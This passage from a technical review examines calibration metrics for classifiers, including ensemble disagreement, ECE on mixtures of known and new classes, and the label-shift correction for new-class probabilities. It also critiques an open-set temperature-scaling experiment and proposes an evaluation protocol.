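Judging by the ECE columns, the type of label doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. ECE here compares confidence with the majority label, so a temperature fitted to single labels from similar data should do well on it, but the single-label temperature did worse in five of the six cases. The sentence pairs in ChaosNLI are unusually ambiguous, so part of the difference probably comes from a mismatch between the fitting and test data. Dogah also fitted the other temperature directly to the Brier score, which gives it an advantage on that measure.

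Dogah concludes that the gap grows with model size on CIFAR-10H and the SNLI part. However, on the SNLI part, BERT-large was right only 53% of the time, compared with 75% for the much smaller DistilBERT, so the models differed in accuracy as well as size.

Collecting several labels per input helps measure uncertainty among known classes. But the annotators' label distributions in both datasets cover only the listed classes, so a classifier's close match to them would not show that it can flag an input that belongs to none of those classes.

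### Disagreement between models

Some developers read the spread of an ensemble's predictions as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Hoarau proposes a way to test the spread in two-class problems. The test groups inputs that get the same set of predictions from the ensemble's members. Within each group, the variance of those predictions should equal their average squared distance from the group's actual class frequency. The expected epistemic calibration error is the average absolute difference between these two numbers over all groups.

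Suppose one network gives each photograph in a group a 0.9 probability of showing a cat, and another gives each a 0.5 probability. The two probabilities have an average of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04. If 70% of the photographs show cats, the average squared distance between the networks' probabilities and the actual proportion is also 0.04, so the error is 0. If 50% show cats, the average squared distance is 0.08, so the error is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04.

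This is a stricter test than ordinary calibration, because it separates groups of inputs that have the same average prediction but different spreads. But it doesn't test whether the amount of disagreement is right. The average squared distance always equals the variance plus (frequency − average prediction)², so the error in each group is the second term alone. If 70% of the photographs show cats, two networks that output 0.7 and 0.7 pass, and so do two that output 1 and 0.4. The measure also needs far more data as the ensemble grows, since the number of possible sets of predictions grows exponentially.

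Hoarau turned CIFAR-10 into ten two-class problems and found large differences between methods. Random forests had the highest error among the methods for which the measure is meant, while two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did well. These tests included no new classes. If one network calls a rabbit a cat and another calls it a dog, their disagreement may be a useful warning, but a test on only cats and dogs can't show how often such disagreement means the animal is neither.

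*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of an ensemble that is calibrated on average but overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and underconfident on familiar ones. It fits a temperature and a second number that stretches or shrinks the differences between the networks' logits. Suppose two networks give cat a lead over dog of 3 and 1 in logits, for an average cat probability of 0.842. Doubling each lead's distance from their mean of 2 changes the leads to 4 and 0 and lowers the average probability to 0.741. If both leads were 2, doubling would change nothing. On text classification tasks, the method lowered log loss by up to 15% compared with existing methods. The fit uses only labelled examples of known classes, so it can't determine how much the networks will disagree on a new class.

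### ECE on a mixture of known and new classes

When rabbits start arriving at a shelter, a test set of cats and dogs doesn't change, so neither does any metric computed on it, including ordinary ECE, V-ECE and the grouping loss. A developer can measure the effect of the rabbits only with a test set that contains some.

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on known inputs at every confidence level, and every new-class input counts as an error because no known label is right. Among all inputs with confidence c, let v(c) be the fraction that belong to new classes. The accuracy at that level is then (1 − v(c)) · c, which is v(c) · c below the confidence. Averaging this gap over all inputs gives

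ECE = ε · (average confidence on new-class inputs)

If 20% of the test data belong to new classes and the average confidence on them is 0.7, ECE is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. For the same classifier, ECE would be 0.035 with a new-class share of 5% and 0.35 with a share of 50%. The benchmark designer's choice of this share, ε, therefore partly determines the result, and results from benchmarks with different shares aren't comparable.

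A classifier can also get a lower ECE on the mixture without recognising any new class. If it is right about 90% of known inputs and 20% of the test data come from new classes, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Giving every prediction a confidence of 0.72 brings ECE to zero, but the classifier is then underconfident by 0.18 on known inputs and equally confident on new ones. If the share of new inputs fell to 5%, accuracy would rise to 0.855 and ECE to 0.135.

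Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected calibration error (ECE) is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If a classifier is calibrated on known classes, ECE equals that difference on a mixture of known and new classes, because the new classes push accuracy below confidence at every confidence level. ECE then depends only on average confidence and overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the classifier is less confident on new-class inputs than on known ones. A more precise estimate of ECE wouldn't show this either.

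### Why a good new-class probability depends on the share

Scoring u(x) directly avoids this problem, but u(x) itself has to change when ε does. By the Bayes correction for label shift, the odds of a new class change by the same factor as the overall odds:

u′ / (1 − u′) = u / (1 − u) · [ε′ / (1 − ε′)] / [ε / (1 − ε)]

Here ε is the share of data from new classes and u is the probability that an input belongs to one, and ε′ and u′ are their values after the shift. An output of 0.9 that is calibrated when half the data come from new classes corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If the share falls to 1%, the overall odds of a new class fall from 1 to 1/99, and the odds for this input fall from 9 to 9/99. The correct probability is then about 0.083.

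This matters in practice because many benchmarks contain a far larger share of new-class inputs than a developer would expect. Suppose a detector outputs 0.9 for 90% of new-class inputs and for 10% of known ones, and 0.1 for all other inputs. Both outputs are calibrated when new-class inputs make up 50% of the total. The table shows how the detector performs at smaller shares, with the Brier score computed as the squared error of the single probability u(x).

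| | ε = 50% | ε = 10% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value for the output 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| Correct value for the output 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Calibration error without correction | 0 | 0.144 | 0.176 |
| Brier score without correction | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Brier score after correction | 0.090 | 0.055 | 0.0092 |
| Brier score of a constant output of ε | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.0099 |
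| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

AUROC is the same at every ε because it depends only on how the detector ranks new inputs against known ones. It therefore can't show that an output of 0.9 has become wrong by more than 0.8. A detector that always outputs ε is perfectly calibrated at every share, but its AUROC is 0.5.

The Brier score (lower is better) reflects both calibration and ranking, but it is meaningful only when compared with the constant output's score. When new classes make up 1% of inputs, the uncorrected detector scores 0.090, which is nine times the constant output's score. After correction, the detector's score is 7% lower than the constant output's, compared with 64% lower when new classes make up 50% of inputs. When new classes are rare, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 rarely gives strong evidence that a particular input is new.

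### Temperature scaling in an open-set experiment

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) is the most direct test of whether ordinary calibration carries over to new classes. They chose six CIFAR-10 classes at random as known and used the other four as new, repeating this five times. They trained a ResNet on the known classes, fitted a temperature on 10% of the training data, and tested the network on all ten classes. One version rejected low-confidence images as unknown, and another used OpenMax, which computes an unknown output from distances between logits. For comparison, they tested an ordinary classifier trained on all ten classes.

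| Setting | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten known classes | 0.069 | 0.011 | 0.255 | 0.244 |
| Six known and four new, confidence threshold | 0.346 | 0.230 | 0.814 | 0.647 |
| Six known and four new, OpenMax | 0.335 | 0.197 | 0.841 | 0.703 |

Temperature scaling removed 84% of the ECE when there were no new classes, but when there were, it removed only 34% with the confidence threshold and 41% with OpenMax. OpenMax ended with a lower ECE than the threshold but a higher Brier score, so neither was clearly better. Lyu and colleagues found the same overall pattern with two other networks and on photographs of house numbers. On the house numbers, where the networks were already well calibrated, temperature scaling lowered the ResNet's open-set ECE only from 0.220 to 0.204.

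Lyu and colleagues correctly conclude that calibration is much harder when new classes are present, but the size of the effect also reflects their choice of classes. They treated four of CIFAR-10's ten classes as new, and each class has the same number of test images, so new classes made up 40% of the test data. If every new-class image counts as an error and the network is calibrated on the known classes, an ECE of 0.230 corresponds to an average confidence of 0.575 on new-class images. With 10% new-class images, the same network would have an ECE of about 0.058. Even if a six-class softmax responded ideally to every new-class image, by giving each known class a probability of 1/6, the ECE at the original 40% would be 0.4 / 6 = 0.067. These figures are approximate because the paper doesn't explain how its ECE counts images that the classifier rejects.

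Their Brier score has a more serious problem. It requires a probability for "unknown", which they compute from the probabilities pₖ of the known classes:

unknown = (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − p₆)

Multiplying together one minus each of the six class probabilities would give the probability that no known class is present if the probabilities came from six independent detectors. Softmax outputs aren't independent, because they always add up to one. The product is largest when all six probabilities are equal, and then it is (5/6)⁶ = 0.335. It stays below 0.368 however many known classes there are, so the formula can never give a new class a probability above one half.

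Ambiguity between known classes also raises the product, and so the score for "unknown". An image that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, three quarters of the maximum. The six known probabilities already add up to one, so including the score for "unknown" can bring the total to as much as 1.335. Rescaling all seven numbers to add up to one would lower the maximum for "unknown" to 0.251.

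This limits the Brier score that any calibration method can achieve in the experiment. A new-class image contributes at least 6 × (1/6)² + (1 − 0.335)² = 0.609. With 40% new-class images, the score can't fall below 0.24, even if the network is perfect on the known classes. (The printed Brier score formula omits the unknown output, probably by mistake. Without that term, each new-class image would contribute at most 1, and the known-class images would need implausibly large errors to bring the total to 0.814.) The experiment shows that temperature scaling doesn't make a closed-set classifier calibrated on a mixture with new classes, but it doesn't show how well a method with a proper unknown output could do.

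### A test of open-set label uncertainty

A better test would measure u(x) and the probabilities of the known classes separately. Log loss over all K + 1 labels divides exactly along these lines. For an input from known class k, it is

−log(1 − u(x)) − log q(k | x, known)

and for an input from a new class it is −log u(x). Suppose the output is 0.617 for cat, 0.083 for dog and 0.3 for neither. If the animal is a cat, the log loss is 0.483, of which 0.357 comes from the 0.3 given to "neither" and 0.126 from the uncertainty between cat and dog. If it is a rabbit, the log loss is 1.204. An ordinary softmax in effect sets u(x) to zero, so a single new-class input makes its log loss infinite.

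The test could proceed as follows:

1. Collect labelled examples of the known classes and of several kinds of new class, including some that closely resemble known classes and some that don't. None of the new classes should appear in the training data, the outlier data or the calibration set, or in the pretraining data if this can be checked.
2. Choose several new-class shares, such as 1%, 10% and 50%. For each share, weight the examples so that the new ones carry a fraction ε of the total weight.
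3. Group the inputs by u(x), and compare the average u(x) in each group with the weighted fraction of new-class inputs. Report the calibration error along with the number of examples in each group.
4. Compute the Brier score or log loss of u(x), and compare it with the score of a constant output of ε.
5. Report AUROC for separating new from known inputs.
6. On the known-class inputs alone, measure the accuracy, classwise calibration and log loss of q(k | x, known).
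7. Repeat the measurements for each kind of new class, and report the results separately rather than only as an average.

Weighting is more efficient than drawing a new test set for each share of new-class inputs. At a share of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 inputs would contain only about ten new-class examples, whereas weighting can use all the available new-class examples at every share. The test still needs many known-class examples, because at small shares the results depend heavily on the few known-class inputs with a high u(x). Deciding whether an input is new or known is a two-class problem, so developers can use the estimators that work best, including V-ECE.

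The report should also state what information the method used about the new-class share ε. A fixed output can't be calibrated at several shares unless it separates new from known inputs perfectly, so it needs the odds correction. Researchers can apply the correction once with the true share, to test the evidence from each input, and once with an estimated share, to test the whole procedure. A method that estimates ε from unlabelled target data needs a fresh unlabelled sample at each share.

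Reporting results separately makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. If u(x) is calibrated with the true share ε but not with the estimated one, the developer needs a better estimate of ε. If AUROC is high but u(x) is miscalibrated even with the true share, recalibrating u(x) on labelled target data may be enough. If AUROC is near 0.5 for one kind of new class, the detector's output contains almost no information about whether such an input is new, and no increasing calibration map can change that.
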